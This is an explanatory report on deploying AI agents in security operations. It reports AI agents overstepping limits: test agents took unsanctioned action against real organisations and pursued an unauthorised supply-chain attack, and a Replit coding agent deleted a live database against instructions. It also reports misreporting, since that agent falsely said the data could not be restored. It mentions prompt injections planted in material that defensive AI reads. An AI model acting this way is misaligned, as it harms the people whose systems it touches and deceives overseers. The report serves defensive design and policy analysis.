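Some of the clearest examples of agents acting without authorisation come from the people who test them for dangerous abilities. AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that others rely on. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

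Other organisations had the same problem as AISI. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

These agents were told to attack targets, though only inside a test. An agent that sorts alerts has much less reason to break into other people's systems, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often it would do so. They are better evidence about confinement, because the agents reached real targets even though the testers knew the models could hack and meant to contain them. A SOC that gives an agent broad administrator rights and relies on written instructions to restrain it would have less protection than the testers thought they had.

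A case from ordinary business is closer to that situation. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. In response, the company separated development databases from live ones.

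A SOC can learn more from Replit's remedy than from the mistake. The agent could delete the data because it had access to it, and an instruction didn't remove that access. A SOC that doesn't want its agent to disable service accounts should likewise give it a login that can't disable them. The agent may still reach the wrong conclusion, but it will have to ask somebody else to act on it.

Attackers can also deliberately cause an agent to fail. Reports from October 2026 describe attackers planting prompt injections in material that defensive AI reads. CrowdStrike had earlier counted more than 90 organisations where attackers put malicious prompts into generative AI tools, but that count covers business tools in general and doesn't separate out those used for defence.

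### The faulty update of July 2024

Security software can cause widespread disruption without an AI agent or an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, and Windows machines that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand over the following days.

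The outage shows how far one mistake can spread when security software has deep access to many machines and acts on them all at once. The faulty update was conventional software, so the outage isn't evidence that AI agents make mistakes. It also makes scripted automation look less safe as an alternative to agents, because the update did exactly the same thing everywhere.

An agent could repeat this kind of failure. Suppose a company has 5,000 computers and its agent wrongly isolates one in a thousand. If the errors are unrelated, the company loses the use of five machines. But if the agent mistakes a routine software update for an attack, it may isolate all 5,000 within minutes. Limiting the agent to 20 isolations an hour would keep the loss to 20 machines in the first hour, and someone would probably report the problem by then.

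The same limit would hold the agent back during a real ransomware outbreak, when isolating thousands of machines quickly might save the company, so a person should be able to lift the limit at once. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

### What governments advise

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners recommends human approval for high-impact actions. Britain's NCSC gives similar advice in *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which tells organisations to master the basics before attempting anything more advanced.

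Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* summarises eight practices that the NCSC agreed with its counterparts in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The first is to give an agent access only to what it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. An agent handling the login alert at the start of this subject might get permission to read the sign-in records and the firewall's logs for an hour, but not to change them. The practices also restrict which actions an agent may take.

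By August, the NCSC was recommending an emergency shutdown for agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, a news item on the guidance, also lists human oversight, logs of agents' actions and a sandbox to limit their access. The agency wants organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could fail and how much autonomy it needs.

Shutting down a failing agent is more complicated in a SOC than in most offices. If an agent starts isolating healthy machines during a real attack, switching it off stops the mistakes but also removes part of the defence. Staff then have to take over the agent's work, which is harder if they have stopped practising it. Someone with the authority to switch it off also has to be awake, and an organisation that bought an agent because it has no night shift may have nobody to do this at night.

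This guidance covers agents in any kind of business, so it gives little weight to the harm that waiting can do. An agent that files invoices can wait until morning for approval with almost no harm. According to Steelwise, the NCSC worries that agents' "actions occur faster than humans can review them", but that speed is one of the main reasons to have an agent in a SOC.

The agencies see a role for agents in cyber defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for AI: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has drawn up a blueprint for a national defence system built on AI agents. The NCSC imagines pairs of agents, one looking for weaknesses and the other defending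 against them, "without necessarily needing human intervention".

That is a plan for a future system, and GCHQ has far more expertise to test it than an ordinary company does. A small business can reasonably follow the cautious document today. But the government's plan suggests that British officials expect some defenders to eventually stop requiring human approval for every step.

### How often such events happen

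A report on one attack can prove that something is possible, but not how common it is. Measuring that requires knowing how many attacks took place in the same period and how many of them used AI. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Unit 42 investigates break-ins that clients bring to it and doesn't publish an account of every one.

Percentages without totals have a similar weakness. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI, which could mean a rise from 100 operations to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Investigators have also become better at recognising signs of AI, so part of any increase may be attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary.

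The NCSC's statements over the autumn show how uncertain the trend is. In September, Martin reported that attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of new patches. The NCSC said much the same alongside its annual report at the start of November, when it noted that exploitation hadn't risen in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, it announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements can all be true if many attackers had switched to AI without the total number of attacks growing much. Alternatively, the change may have become visible only in November.

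Failures by defensive agents are probably even harder to count. A company whose agent disconnected the wrong server has little reason to announce it, and customers who notice the disruption may never learn the cause. AISI disclosed its incident because it is a public body that studies such behaviour, and Lemkin publicly described the deleted database. The small number of published failures is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe. A few dramatic attacks also do little to show that most attackers now use agents.

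Almost everyone who publishes these accounts gains from them. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attackers, and Unit 42 ends its report by promoting a service called Frontier AI Defense. An AI company's report on misuse can also show how capable its model is. Anthropic's account is more credible where it includes unflattering facts, such as that Claude invented results and that the attackers easily deceived it. AISI sells nothing, and it published the conditions that weaken its main finding.

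The larger security services could fairly easily supply the missing figures. A company that monitors thousands of networks could publish how many attacks it saw in a year, how many showed signs of AI, and how long each took. It could also publish how many accounts its own agents disabled, how many machines they isolated, and how many of these a person later had to restore.
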